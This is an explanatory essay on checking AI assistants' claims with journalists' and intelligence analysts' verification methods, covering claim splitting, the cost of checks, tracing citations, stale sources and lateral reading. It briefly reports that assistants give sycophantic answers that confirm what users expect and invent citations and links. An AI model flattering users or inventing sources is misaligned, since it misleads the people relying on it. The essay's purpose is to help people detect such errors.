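# Checking what AI assistants say with the verification methods of journalism and intelligence analysis

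## How journalists and intelligence analysts verify claims, and how an AI assistant's claims differ

Verification means checking whether a statement is true before relying on it or passing it on. Journalists do it before they publish, and intelligence analysts do it before they report to officials. Both groups witness little of what they write about, so they depend on people and documents and have developed procedures for deciding which sources to believe and how much.

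People who use AI assistants, the chatbots built on language models, now face a similar problem. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) cites an Ipsos poll, now a year old, in which at least 46% of Americans reported using AI tools to look for information. An assistant's answer typically contains several claims, which are statements that are true or false and that someone can check separately. The procedures of newsrooms and intelligence agencies could help people check these claims, but they were developed for human sources, and some depend on facts about people that do not hold for a language model.

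### News as a chain of testimony

*Fact-Checking as Idea and Practice in Journalism* (Graves and Amazeen, 2019) quotes a popular handbook that calls the essence of journalism "a discipline of verification". Time magazine and The New Yorker set up the first dedicated fact-checking departments in the 1920s. By one estimate, the major American newsweeklies of the 1980s employed one checker for every three or four correspondents. Time and Newsweek closed their departments in 1996. Daily newspapers typically had no dedicated checkers and relied on copy editors, who had many other duties.

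Since the early 2000s, "fact-checking" has also meant publishing an assessment of a statement someone else has already made in public. In February 2018, an annual census counted 149 nonpartisan groups doing this in 53 countries. According to Graves and Amazeen, most of them follow similar steps. They pick out discrete factual statements, not opinions, consult independent authorities, and show their evidence so that readers can repeat the check. Someone checking an AI assistant's answer is in much the same position as these fact-checkers, because the answer already exists and the checker has no notes or recordings from when it was produced.

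Reporters learn most of what they know from testimony, meaning what other people tell them. Godler, Reich and Miller (2020) point out in *Social epistemology as a new paradigm for journalism and media studies* that many media scholars have found this troubling, as if only facts a reporter had established in person could count as knowledge. Most philosophers who study testimony instead treat it as a normal source of knowledge, since nobody can learn more than a little by direct inquiry, but they disagree about whether a listener may trust a speaker by default.

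Coddington and Molyneux, in *Making sources visible*, illustrate how testimony works in a news story with the proposition "The city began fixing potholes on Main Street today." Adding "the mayor said" gives the reader second-hand evidence for it. Adding that work crews were visible this afternoon gives evidence that is first-hand, at least for the reporter. A story that cites another news outlet rests on third-hand evidence or worse. Documents also depend on earlier sources. Even a passport is an indirect account, because it relies on other papers showing that the holder is a citizen.

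Every extra link adds another party who may have misperceived or misreported something. If three people each pass a fact on correctly nine times in ten, and their errors are unrelated, the fact arrives intact about 73% of the time. But distance is only a rough guide to quality. Coddington and Molyneux note that a sworn affidavit can be far more reliable than other indirect evidence, such as a puffy press release.

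Most of the news in their own data was second-hand. They coded 908 stories that six American news organizations published in 2007, 2013 and 2019, and found first-hand observation in 12% of them. The share was 18% for national newspapers and 4% for digital outlets. For about two-thirds of the sources, the story gave no substantive description beyond the name and title, so readers had little help in judging them. The study measured what appears on the page. Reporters may have seen or asked more than they wrote down, but readers see only the published story.

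The main norms of verification are meant to keep this chain short and visible. Most of them appear in the Code of Ethics that the Society of Professional Journalists in the United States used until October 2026 (SPJ, 2014). Reporters should go to the original source whenever they can, for example by reading a court ruling rather than a summary of it. They should identify their sources clearly so the public can judge those sources' reliability and motives. They should seek out the people a story criticizes and let them respond, partly out of fairness and partly to check the story, since those people often know exactly where it is wrong. When a mistake gets through, the newsroom should correct it promptly and prominently.

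That code does not mention the best-known norm, finding a second source. The norm comes from investigative journalism, where every claim needs two sources, according to the book chapter *Fact-checking, False Balance and ‘Fake News’*. Other journalists recognize this as an ideal, but everyday practice falls well short of it. The chapter cites a 2008 British study by Lewis and colleagues of news stories that came wholly or mainly from press releases and news wires. The press made a discernible attempt to verify the material or put it in context in only half of these stories, and did so meaningfully in fewer than one in five. Anyone comparing AI assistants with journalism should therefore specify whether they mean its norms or the average news story.

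### Evidence about a source's evidence

Reporters often have to decide whether to believe someone when they have no second source and cannot check the facts themselves. To study how they decide, Godler and Reich (2017), in *Journalistic evidence*, reconstructed how 847 items in Israeli print, radio, online and television news were made, and collected detailed data on the steps reporters took to cross-check each one. The reporters could not validate every piece of information, but they systematically used what Godler and Reich call "evidence of (sources') evidence", meaning signs of how a source knows something and how well.

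Suppose a fire chief tells a reporter that a warehouse fire began in faulty wiring. The reporter cannot inspect the wiring and would not know what to look for, but she can ask who examined the building and what they found. Godler and Reich call this procedural evidence, which concerns the reasoning behind a statement. The chief's position, his training and the consequences he would face for lying are social evidence. If he contradicts himself or avoids a follow-up question, she has psychological evidence about his sincerity. If his reasoning is too technical for her to assess, she can check whether his statements about earlier fires turned out to be right.

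Godler and Reich hold that evidence of this kind can, at least sometimes, be as sound a basis for a story as a second source. That seems right in principle, but reporters use such evidence unevenly. *Fact-checking, False Balance and ‘Fake News’* cites research in which Dutch journalists believed that highly placed people had no reason to lie and could not risk it. It also cites studies of science news in which journalists were at least as likely to choose the most prominent or outspoken scientist as the most reliable one.

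Godler and Reich suggested that even deceitful sources tend not to lie about points that others can readily refute. According to the chapter, Donald Trump's political career upended this assumption. Inferring that a claim is true because the source would be caught lying is reasonable only if the source minds being caught, and this condition matters a great deal for AI assistants.

A dispute over Israel's Iron Dome missile defense system shows how reporters can use the signs. Officials claimed that the system was highly successful at intercepting projectiles from Gaza, and an Israeli expert agreed. An expert at MIT put the success rate extremely low. Godler and colleagues argue that reporters with no training in ballistics could have made headway. The MIT expert had argued that the angles of interception were impossible. The Israeli expert never rebutted this, and he had a long affiliation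 with the industry that produced the system. Reporters could also have looked up what the experts had claimed about Patriot interceptors during the Gulf War, and they could have seen the amount of destruction on the ground. Godler and colleagues think most Israeli journalists neglected all this. None of these signs proves who was right, but together they would have given a reporter reason to favor one side.

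Intelligence agencies face the same problem, but the analyst who reads a report has usually never met its source and may not be allowed to learn who the source is. She cannot watch for evasions or ask how he knows. The officer who deals with the source has to evaluate him instead, and agencies record that evaluation as a grade attached to the report. The best-known grading scheme is the Admiralty Code. Journalists have nothing comparable. Coddington and Molyneux observe that reporters weigh evidence by a hierarchy, as lawyers and intelligence officers do, but that theirs is hardly systematic and changes from case to case. The reader of an assistant's answer is like the analyst in that she cannot reach whoever first established the facts, unless the answer names the source.

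### How an assistant produces a claim

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one word or part of a word at a time. Its developers train it on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions, and then train it further to give useful answers. Suppose a user asks when a treaty took effect, and the assistant answers from training alone, without looking up the date. The model produces a continuation that training has made likely. If many of the training texts gave the same date, that continuation is usually correct. If hardly any gave the date, the model can still produce one, because sentences of that kind usually contain a date. Either way, the answer comes without a record of the texts that shaped it.

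Many assistants can also search. The software sends a query to a search engine or a collection of documents and copies passages from the results into the model's input, and the model writes its answer as a continuation of that text. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It improves accuracy and usually gives the user a page to open. But the model still works by prediction, so its answer can misstate the page or mix the page's contents with material from training, without marking which is which. The page itself may also be wrong. In February 2025, as Shao recounts, Google's AI Overview, which summarizes search results, presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers.

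When an assistant takes a claim from a retrieved page, a checker can open the page, see whether it supports the claim, and then ask where the page got it. A claim from training comes with no page to open, so the checker must look for evidence from scratch. Answers often mix the two kinds of claim, and a link at the end of a paragraph does not show which of its sentences the linked page supports.

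Either way, a false claim can read exactly like a true one. When a person makes a claim, fluency is weak evidence that it is true. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, as Godler and colleagues describe, held that lying takes mental effort and telling the truth does not, and he considered this one reason to trust what others say. People also tend to slow down or become vague when they are guessing. A language model needs no extra effort to produce a false sentence, and its grammar and confident tone come from the same process whether or not its training text contained the fact. Shao suggests that fluency, coherence and an authoritative tone may make such errors persuasive, but calls this speculative until it is tested.

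How often assistants err depends heavily on the subject. Shao cites a 2025 test on scientific topics with a broad consensus, in which only 0.6% of the academic references ChatGPT gave were fabricated, considerably fewer than in earlier studies. Shao also argues that errors will persist as long as models work by predicting the next word. That may be so, but it doesn't establish how many errors there will be, and newer models have improved. Errors are still a problem for the checker when they are rare, because one false claim among fifty true ones arouses less suspicion than one among five.

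### What happens to a reporter's signs

The reporter first wanted to know how the fire chief knew. An AI assistant in the chief's place has never been to a fire. It can answer the question "how do you know?", but the model generates that explanation the same way it generated the original claim, so the explanation also needs checking. Retrieval partly solves this problem, because the reporter can then consider how whoever wrote the retrieved page knew.

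Journalists give slightly more credit to passers-by with no stake in a story, but it would be hasty to give an AI assistant the same credit, because its answers can be slanted even when nobody intended to mislead this user about this fact. Shao notes that assistants can produce sycophantic answers, which confirm what the user seems to expect, and the company behind an assistant has its own commercial interests. Users can also learn very little by looking for evasiveness or nervousness, because developers train assistants to keep a steady and helpful tone.

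An AI model does have a track record, and in one way it is better than a fire chief's, because testers can ask the model thousands of questions and count its mistakes. But the resulting score is an average across subjects, and accuracy varies widely between them. The score also applies to only one version of the model, which the developer may replace within months.

A chief who misleads the press may damage his reputation, and he knows this while he is speaking. A model faces no such loss. The company that deploys it sometimes does, as when Air Canada faced legal consequences in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) because a chatbot on its website had misled a customer about bereavement fares. Cases like this give companies a reason to reduce errors overall, but they do not make a model more careful about any particular sentence. Readers therefore cannot infer that a model's claim is true because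 a false one would be easy to refute. Shao mentions invented citations that appeared in legal filings, where a judge or opposing lawyer could expose them with a quick search. A human lawyer would have strong reasons not to invent something so easy to disprove, and readers who assume the same of a model will trust the details they should check.

If an assistant makes a poor witness, it may be better to treat it as an instrument. Whether it can count as a source at all is a separate question. Godler and colleagues argue that people who rely on a technology for knowledge share responsibility with those who created it, and that they can do their part without being engineers. They can learn roughly how the tool works, ask experts and other users about it, and cross-check a sample of its output. The Center for Investigative Reporting in San Francisco did something like this when it built a database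 of California schools in earthquake hazard zones. The records came from several agencies and contained misspellings and school names that did not match. A reporter compared the database with his own interviews and documents, and the team became confident in it only once it began to agree with them.

### An example answer

Suppose a freelance reporter asks an assistant whether the SPJ's ethics code allows her to draft articles with AI. The answer below is invented, but it concerns a real event. Its eight claims are numbered so that each can be discussed separately.

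The Society of Professional Journalists approved a revised Code of Ethics in October 2026 (1), the first revision since 2014 (2), with 93% of votes in favor (3). The revised code bars journalists from publishing articles drafted by AI (4) and drops the instruction to "give voice to the voiceless" (5). The society's ethics committee cited falling trust in the media as a reason for the changes (6). The society wrote its first code in 1926 (7). The code is not legally enforceable (8).

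The claims vary in quality, though all are written equally smoothly. Claims 1, 2 and 3 match SPJ Colorado's announcement, *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026). ABC News' *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* (2026) also supports claim 2, though it is a wire story, which one agency writes and many outlets carry. Claim 6 agrees with *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026), an article in CJR, a magazine about the press. On claim 8, SPJ stated alongside the 2014 version that the First Amendment rules out legal enforcement. Claim 7 is false because of one word. The society adopted a code in 1926, but it borrowed the text from the American Society of Newspaper Editors and did not write its own until 1973.

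Claim 4, the one the freelancer asked about, is probably false as well. The draft that CJR described in August made journalists responsible for their work whatever tools they use, but did not ban using AI to research, outline or write articles. The same draft replaced the line about the voiceless, which supports claim 5. But the chairman of the ethics committee expected some changes before the October convention, so settling either claim requires reading the approved text, which the society has put online.

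## Choosing which claims to check

Unlike the invented answer about the SPJ's ethics code, which had numbered claims, real answers come as ordinary prose, and they often contain more claims than anyone has time to check. For *WildClaims*, Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues (2025) extracted the factual claims from 7,587 ChatGPT replies to real users. One extraction method found 4.1 claims per reply on average, and another found 12.0. The researchers considered 40% of a sample from the shorter lists worth checking against outside sources, and 64% of a sample from the longer ones, which works out at roughly two to eight claims per reply. Some of these claims appeared where the user had not asked for information. For example, one user wanted a mock lawsuit, and ChatGPT's draft relied on an Ontario "Torture Act" that does not exist.

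A checker therefore has to divide the answer into claims and decide which ones are worth checking before she looks anything up.

### Dividing an answer into claims

A sentence is usually too large to check as a single claim. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had AI systems write short biographies and paid freelancers to compare them with Wikipedia. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts it did not. Calling such a sentence true or false would be misleading, so Min and colleagues scored each fact separately. The human work cost about $4 per biography, so they automated it. A language model splits the text into short facts, and software compares each one with passages from Wikipedia. SAFE, a 2024 method that *HalluLens* (2025) describes, also splits text into single facts but looks for evidence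 with a search engine.

Splitting text into separate claims can remove context that a claim needs. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a podcast episode on electric vehicles in which the host's free-market views clashed with John Smith's support for government regulations. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a checker might find that Smith opposes healthcare regulation and wrongly mark the claim false. Metropolitansky and Larson suggest testing whether restoring the missing context would change the verdict. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, add that a claim should regain only the context it needs to stand alone.

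Splitting can also go too far, because it has no natural end. Metropolitansky and Larson start with a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York and arrive at the claim "California exists". Such trivial claims waste a checker's time and distort accuracy scores. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, note that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating ten times that he is a human. Their remedy is to count only claims that are informative and do not repeat one another. Even without such tricks, the number of claims depends heavily on the method. When Metropolitansky and Larson ran four methods on the same collection of Microsoft Copilot answers, the totals they compared ranged from 7,420 to 27,717. A report of "95% of claims verified" is therefore of little use to readers who can't see the list of claims.

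*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) aims to keep a claim's context without making the claim too large. In its example, "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments," the population figure is the core of the claim, and the year and the exclusion are qualifiers. The checking model gets all three together but marks which part is wrong, so a claim with a wrong year loses one point of three. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, TriQua's scores were slightly closer to human scores than those of two rival methods, with each of the five models tested. With the main model, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by 8.2 percentage points on average, compared with 8.5 and 9.0 for its rivals.

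Sometimes it is better to check a claim whole than to split it into parts. When Liu and colleagues gave models short claims together with the evidence, the models did best when they judged each claim whole. Splitting made them too strict, because rejecting one part could lead them to reject the entire claim. Splitting may help more when the checker still has to search for evidence, but the experiment did not test this.

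Splitting a claim can also hide an error, as the SPJ answer shows. Someone could easily split its false claim, "The society wrote its first code in 1926", into "the society has written a code" and "the society had a code in 1926". Both parts are true, so a checker who confirmed them separately would pass the false claim.

Someone splitting an answer by hand can borrow a few rules from these systems:

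- Copy the wording exactly. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives its extraction model this instruction even for implausible claims, because a paraphrase may silently correct the error.
- Account for every person, organization and place in the sentence, and drop near-repeats, as *CREDENCE* (2026) requires.
- Write down how the parts connect. *TRUST Agents* (2026) records causal links as well as single claims. If an answer states that a policy reduced unemployment, confirming that unemployment fell does not settle whether the policy was the reason.

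### Checking every line, or only some

Some magazines check everything. The writer marks which source supports each fact and hands over notes, recordings and contact details. A checker who had no part in the reporting then goes through the story line by line, and may call the people in it again. *The State of Fact-Checking in Science Journalism* (Borel, 2018), a survey for a program at MIT, reports that Discover Magazine allowed three to four hours for a 235-word item and up to 25 hours for a 3,100-word feature.

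The average ChatGPT reply in Joko and colleagues' data was 219 words. Borel found that fact-checkers earn about $28 to $34 an hour on average. At those rates, checking one such reply to Discover's standard would cost roughly $80 to $140, which hardly anyone would pay.

Daily news outlets check selected claims rather than every one. The reporter is responsible for the facts, editors question whatever looks doubtful, and copy editors may confirm names and dates. Many editors told Borel's team that they used a "sniff test", checking a statement only if it sounded wrong based on their experience. Of the outlets that answered the survey, 34% assigned checking to designated fact-checkers and 15% to copy editors. The rest mostly left it to writers and editors. Only 79 of the 247 outlets on the mailing list answered, and those that take checking seriously may have been more willing to reply.

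Even magazines that check every line in print often don't do so online. For *Where Do Facts Matter?* (2018), Sivek and Bloyd-Peshkin interviewed research editors at 11 prominent American magazines. Three magazines did not check online stories, five checked only long investigative ones, and three did a shorter check that focused on details like names, dates and spellings.

A shortened check of this kind covers the claims that are easiest to check, but other claims are more likely to be wrong. Sivek and Bloyd-Peshkin cite a 1990 study in which Shapiro watched 13 checkers work through 15 magazine stories. The checkers approved 80% of the clearly objective items they stopped at, but only 43% of the subjective ones, such as generalizations and inferences from data.

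Canadian newspaper journalists described similar habits in *Verification as a Strategic Ritual* (2013), an interview study by Ivor Shapiro (a different Shapiro) and colleagues. All 28 said they always checked the spelling of names. Hong, who covered the study for Ryerson University's journalism school, reports that they considered a misspelled name a very visible error that could damage their credibility. Otherwise their routines varied. According to Poynter (2013), they relayed some statements on one person's word and rigorously cross-checked others. They usually accepted what people told them about their own lives. Shapiro and colleagues concluded that journalists check small, easy facts but "a larger but greyer assertion, not so much", unless it is defamatory. The study relied on the journalists' own accounts, which the researchers could not confirm.

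Barnoy and Reich (2019) offer an explanation in *The When, Why, How and So-What of Verifications*. They interviewed reporters about how particular stories came together and compared items the reporters had verified with those they had not. Whether reporters checked depended mainly on their estimates of risk and opportunity. Many checks were shallow attempts to reduce risk or get technical details right, and ambitious checks, such as investigations, were scarce. This fits the Canadian study, since a misspelled name is a risk to the reporter even if it matters little to the reader.

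### Trusting a source by default

The reporters in Barnoy and Reich's study trusted their sources unless they had a "defeater", Barnoy and Reich's term for a belief or piece of evidence that conflicts with what the source said. Nobody could put out a newspaper without some rule like this, but it is safe only if most of what sources say is true and false statements usually come with some warning.

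Suppose 5% of a source's claims are false, and true claims never look suspicious. If 60% of the false claims show some warning sign, a claim without one has about a 2% chance of being false. If only 10% of them do, the chance is still about 4.5%, so the checker learns almost nothing from the fact that a claim looks fine.

Default trust sometimes fails badly with human sources too. In 2014 Rolling Stone published an account of a campus rape that it later retracted. In *When Sources Lie*, Böhmke blames the reporter for relying far too heavily on the alleged victim's word, and warns that sources can sound confident and consistent but still be wrong. The magazine had a fact-checking process, as Borel notes, but the story cost it millions of dollars in defamation suits.

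An AI assistant is closer to the 10% case than to the 60% case, since its false claims usually read just like its true ones. The sniff test also works less well for users than for editors. A science editor can notice that a figure looks wrong because she has read hundreds of similar stories, but people often ask an assistant about things they don't know, which makes a wrong answer harder for them to notice.

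One warning sign is an answer that contradicts itself or something the user knows. In Min and colleagues' tests, models made more errors about obscure people and in the later parts of biographies. The tests used 2023 models, so the results suggest where to look but don't measure today's risk. Low stated confidence could also be a warning sign, but only if training has made the model's stated confidence match how often it is right.

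Default trust, in the sense of believing whatever sounds right, is therefore a poor rule for an assistant, though it is still reasonable for claims on which little depends. *Attacks by Content* (2025) makes a similar point about AI agents that read web pages. Finding evidence takes a lot of work, so an agent may accept or reject some claims after a simpler check, for instance when the stakes are low.

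### When a check is worth its cost

Professional fact-checkers have criteria for choosing claims, but these serve the public more than a single user. Cazzamatta (2025), in *The truth game*, interviewed 40 fact-checkers and analyzed 3,154 of their articles from eight countries. A claim normally had to be something that can be true or false, be checkable with existing evidence, and be spreading widely enough that debunking it would not just give it more attention. Fact-checkers then considered factors such as timeliness and the speaker's prominence. *MedFact* (2025) applies similar criteria to medical answers written by AI, choosing claims by popularity, public interest, impact and timeliness.

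An assistant's answer usually goes to one person. A wrong dose for a rare drug may interest nobody else and still hurt the patient who reads it. For that patient, the conditions about checkability still matter, but she needs to choose claims by their impact on her own decision rather than by their popularity.

A simple inequality combines these considerations. Let p be the chance that a claim is wrong, d the share of errors that the check would catch, L the loss from relying on the claim if it is wrong, and c the cost of checking. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With one, she pays c and still suffers the errors that the check misses, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is cheaper when

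p × d × L > c.

Suppose a client offers the freelancer from the SPJ example a job, worth £500 to her, writing articles drafted with AI. She will turn it down if the code bars such articles, as claim 4 states it does. If she believes the claim and it is wrong, she loses £500. Reading the approved code takes ten minutes, which she values at £5. She puts the chance of an error at 5% and assumes the check would catch 80% of errors, since she might misread the text. The check is then worth 0.05 × 0.8 × £500 = £20, well above its cost. For a £50 job it would be worth only £2, so she should skip it. The check breaks even when the job is worth £125.

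She will rarely know p, but she doesn't need an exact figure. For the £500 job, checking is worthwhile as long as p is above 1.25%, or one in 80. Many claims from an assistant will pass that test when real money depends on them. d deserves more thought, because it depends on the kind of check. Asking the same assistant whether it is sure may take almost no time and catch very few errors.

The inequality leaves out the chance that a check makes her reject a true claim, and what Barnoy and Reich call opportunity, such as a better story that turns up along the way. It also treats claims one at a time, although one document often settles several. The approved code, for example, would settle claim 5, about the "voiceless" line, with almost no extra work. When one check covers several claims, she should add up their values before comparing the total with c. If she has time for only a few checks,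 she should start with those that offer the most value relative to c.

Claim 7, the one about 1926, is false, but she doesn't need to check it because her decision about the client doesn't depend on it. If she later put that claim in an article, and a published error would cost her £150 in corrections and goodwill, the check would be worth £6 and she should make it.

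## Tracing a claim to its origin

Once the checker has chosen a claim, she needs to find out where it came from. Reporters work backwards, from the version in front of them to the person or document that first established the fact. With an AI assistant's answer, the starting point is usually a link, and she can ask five questions about it in this order:

1. Does the cited page exist?
2. Does it support what the answer states?
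3. Is it the origin of the claim or a retelling?
4. Is it current?
5. Who stands behind it?

The order saves work, since there is no point in researching the publisher of a page that doesn't contain the claim.

### How often assistants get their sources wrong

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest tests of assistants' answers about news. For the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions in late May and early June 2025. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists at the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy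 at 20%.

Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure. It had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 18%. The journalists found that in 54% of its answers, Gemini attributed a claim to a broadcaster but linked to a different site or to nothing. They saw this in no more than 4% of any other assistant's answers. The EBU and BBC suspect that asking the assistants to use a particular broadcaster may have prompted this behavior, so it may be rarer with ordinary questions. The journalists were also rating how these products handled their own employers' work, which may have made them stricter than outsiders.

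The BBC had run an earlier round by itself. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. There seems to have been no third round yet. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still used the 2025 figures.

The term "sourcing issue" covers three failures that a checker should distinguish. An assistant may invent a source, cite a real source that does not support the claim, or cite one that supports it but is weak, such as an anonymous forum post. An invented source or one that doesn't support the claim gives the checker no evidence, although the claim may still be true. A weak source gives her some evidence, and she has to decide how much.

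An earlier test mainly measured whether AI tools could identify a source at all. In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported on 1,600 queries that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism ran on eight AI search tools. Each query contained an excerpt from a news article and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers chose excerpts that brought up the original article in the first three results of an ordinary Google search, yet the AI tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. The tools seldom declined to answer and sometimes invented links. The paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than the free ones.

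The Tow Center's figure is not directly comparable to the EBU's, because the Tow Center tested an unusual task, identifying an article from an excerpt. More recent tests have examined the sources in ordinary answers, and some measure the three failures separately.

### Opening the link

Invented sources are the easiest failure to detect. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) used software to open links given by ten AI systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. When a link failed, they used the software to look for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. They counted the link as invented if they found no copy, because a copy would mean that the page had once existed. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links failed and 3% to 13% were probably invented.

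The highest failure rates came from Gemini's "deep research" mode, in which the assistant runs many searches and writes a long report. It averaged 113 links per question, but a long list of links doesn't indicate quality. In a second set of questions, GPT-5.1 gave 46 links per question and 8.5% of them failed, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 11 and 4.2% failed. Failure rates also varied by subject. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

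A checker can follow the same steps by hand. If a link fails, she pastes the address into the Wayback Machine. If the archive has a copy, she reads it and tries to find out why the page disappeared, since the publisher may have withdrawn it. If it has no copy, she searches the publisher's site for the title, because the assistant may have named a real article but given the wrong address. A missing copy suggests that the assistant invented the link but does not prove it, because the archive does not hold every page.

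If the person checking a claim still finds no source, she should treat it as unsourced rather than assume the publisher deleted the page. NRK, Norway's public broadcaster, worried that people would make that assumption when assistants invented links to NRK articles on polarizing topics.

Developers can fix most of this problem. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links and let them correct their answers. The share of links that failed fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and to below 1% for the other two models. The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because a site blocked automated visits, but most of a sample of these worked. A smaller model did much worse because it kept proposing links that the tool had flagged.

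Link checking does nothing about the other two failures. It could even hide them if a model replaced a dead link with any working page on the same subject.

### Comparing the page with the answer

If the page opens, the checker looks for the claim on it. Estimates of how often she will find it vary widely. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) split 7,491 of Google's AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the full text of every page the overview cited. About 89% of the claims were consistent with the cited pages, 7% appeared on none of them, and a cited page contradicted 2.7%. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) looked at Google's summaries on medical topics and found that the cited text supported only 47% of the 12,175 statements that its software could compare with their citations.

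Differences in method probably explain some of the gap, though medicine may also be a harder subject. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* counted a statement as supported if any page cited in the summary supported it, while the medical study checked statements against their own citations. Both studies also used software to judge support, and a stricter program will find less of it. The 89% figure is probably too high for someone who opens only the link beside a sentence.

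The quickest way to compare a page with a claim is to search the page for the most specific part of the claim, such as a figure or a name, and then read the text around it, because a correct figure can mislead without its context. ChatGPT told one of the broadcasters that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analyzed in 2024. Both numbers were on the cited page, but according to the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion to the EBU and BBC study, the page also explained that only 29 of the 219 events had enough data to assess. Climate change had therefore intensified 86% of the events that scientists could judge, whereas ChatGPT's wording suggested 11%.

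The checker should also identify who made the claim in the source. Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history, but its source was an interview with a politician who held that opinion. The checker should compare direct quotations with the source word for word. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as calling something a "stupid trade war", when his words were "It's a very stupid thing to do."

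Deep research systems often divide work among several AI agents, which can make unsupported claims harder to recognize. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces errors through one such system. In one case, the agent that ran the searches invented a claim and attached links to real articles that did not contain it. A second agent copied the claim and the links into its notes, and both appeared in the final report. In another case, the last agent turned an invented procedure into a vaguer statement and kept the citations. This made the error harder to notice because there were fewer details to look up.

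### Finding the origin

A page can support a claim without being its origin. Evidentiary distance is the number of steps between a text and the event it describes. Coddington and Molyneux point out that even a reporter's own observation is hearsay by the time it reaches her readers. Another site that rewrites her article adds a step, and an assistant that summarizes the rewrite adds one more.

News articles often report events secondhand. In Coddington and Molyneux's sample of American news, less than a tenth of newspaper stories cited other media, but up to a third of stories from digital outlets did. The stories indicated how the reporter had obtained the information for only 24% of sources. A checker who traces a claim to a news article therefore often has to keep looking for its origin, and the article may give her little indication of where to look.

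In the EBU and BBC study, Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk gave a Nazi salute. In its answer, Gemini attributed a claim about Musk's appeal to extremist groups to a Wikipedia page, without linking to it. The page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and referred to a paywalled article in Le Monde. A reader without a subscription could not find out who had first made the claim, and could safely report only that Wikipedia attributed it to unnamed media.

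Sometimes it is harder to see that a page is retelling someone else's report. The Belgian broadcaster RTBF found that assistants presented news agency reports on its site as its own journalism, and the tools the Tow Center tested cited syndicated and copied versions of articles. To find the origin, a checker can look for an agency's name in the byline, follow the page's links, and search for a distinctive phrase to find the earliest version. She can stop when she reaches someone who was in a position to know, or when the next step would take more effort than it is worth.

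The origin depends on the claim. In the SPJ example, the origin of claim 4, that the revised code bars articles drafted by AI, is the text of the approved code. The origin of claim 3, about the 93% vote, is the society's count, and the origin of claim 6, about the committee's reasons, is whatever the committee said or wrote.

Some claims trace back to AI-generated text. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* describes an answer in which Gemini supported a statement about Greenland by citing a shared Gemini conversation. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. This is a rough estimate, because AI-written text is hard to identify reliably. An AI-written page may summarize good sources accurately, but if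 it names none, the checker has to start again from the claim itself. A second cited page may not help, since both pages may share an origin.

### Checking the date

A claim can be false even when a real, reputable source supports it, because the facts may have changed since the source was published. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC page from 2006. It told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that NATO had 30 members, citing a CBC story from 2023, although NATO had 32 by the time of the question. ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after his death, but the page it cited had the correct information, so a newer source would not have helped.

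The same problem appears in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, which put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were reliable, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. It is therefore worth checking which place a page covers as well as its date.

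The publication date may not show how old the information is, because an article from this month can use a survey from five years ago. The checker should find the date of the information itself, then search for anything that could have changed it since, such as a court ruling, an election or a correction.

In the SPJ example, an assistant might cite CJR's August article for claim 5, about the "voiceless" line. The link would work and the article would seem to support the claim. But the article describes a draft, so even if it is accurate, it is the wrong source for the code approved in October.

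### Reading laterally

To find out who is behind an unfamiliar page, professional fact-checkers tend to leave it almost at once and search for what others say about the publisher, which researchers call lateral reading. Many people instead study the page's design, references and "About" section, all of which the publisher controls.

Wineburg and McGrew compared the two habits in *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019) by watching 10 fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate websites. One task used articles about bullying from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for the field, and the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that broke away from it over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's site looked professional, and most students judged it the more reliable of the two. Historians often thought both were reliable.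 The fact-checkers looked up the organizations and quickly learned the difference.

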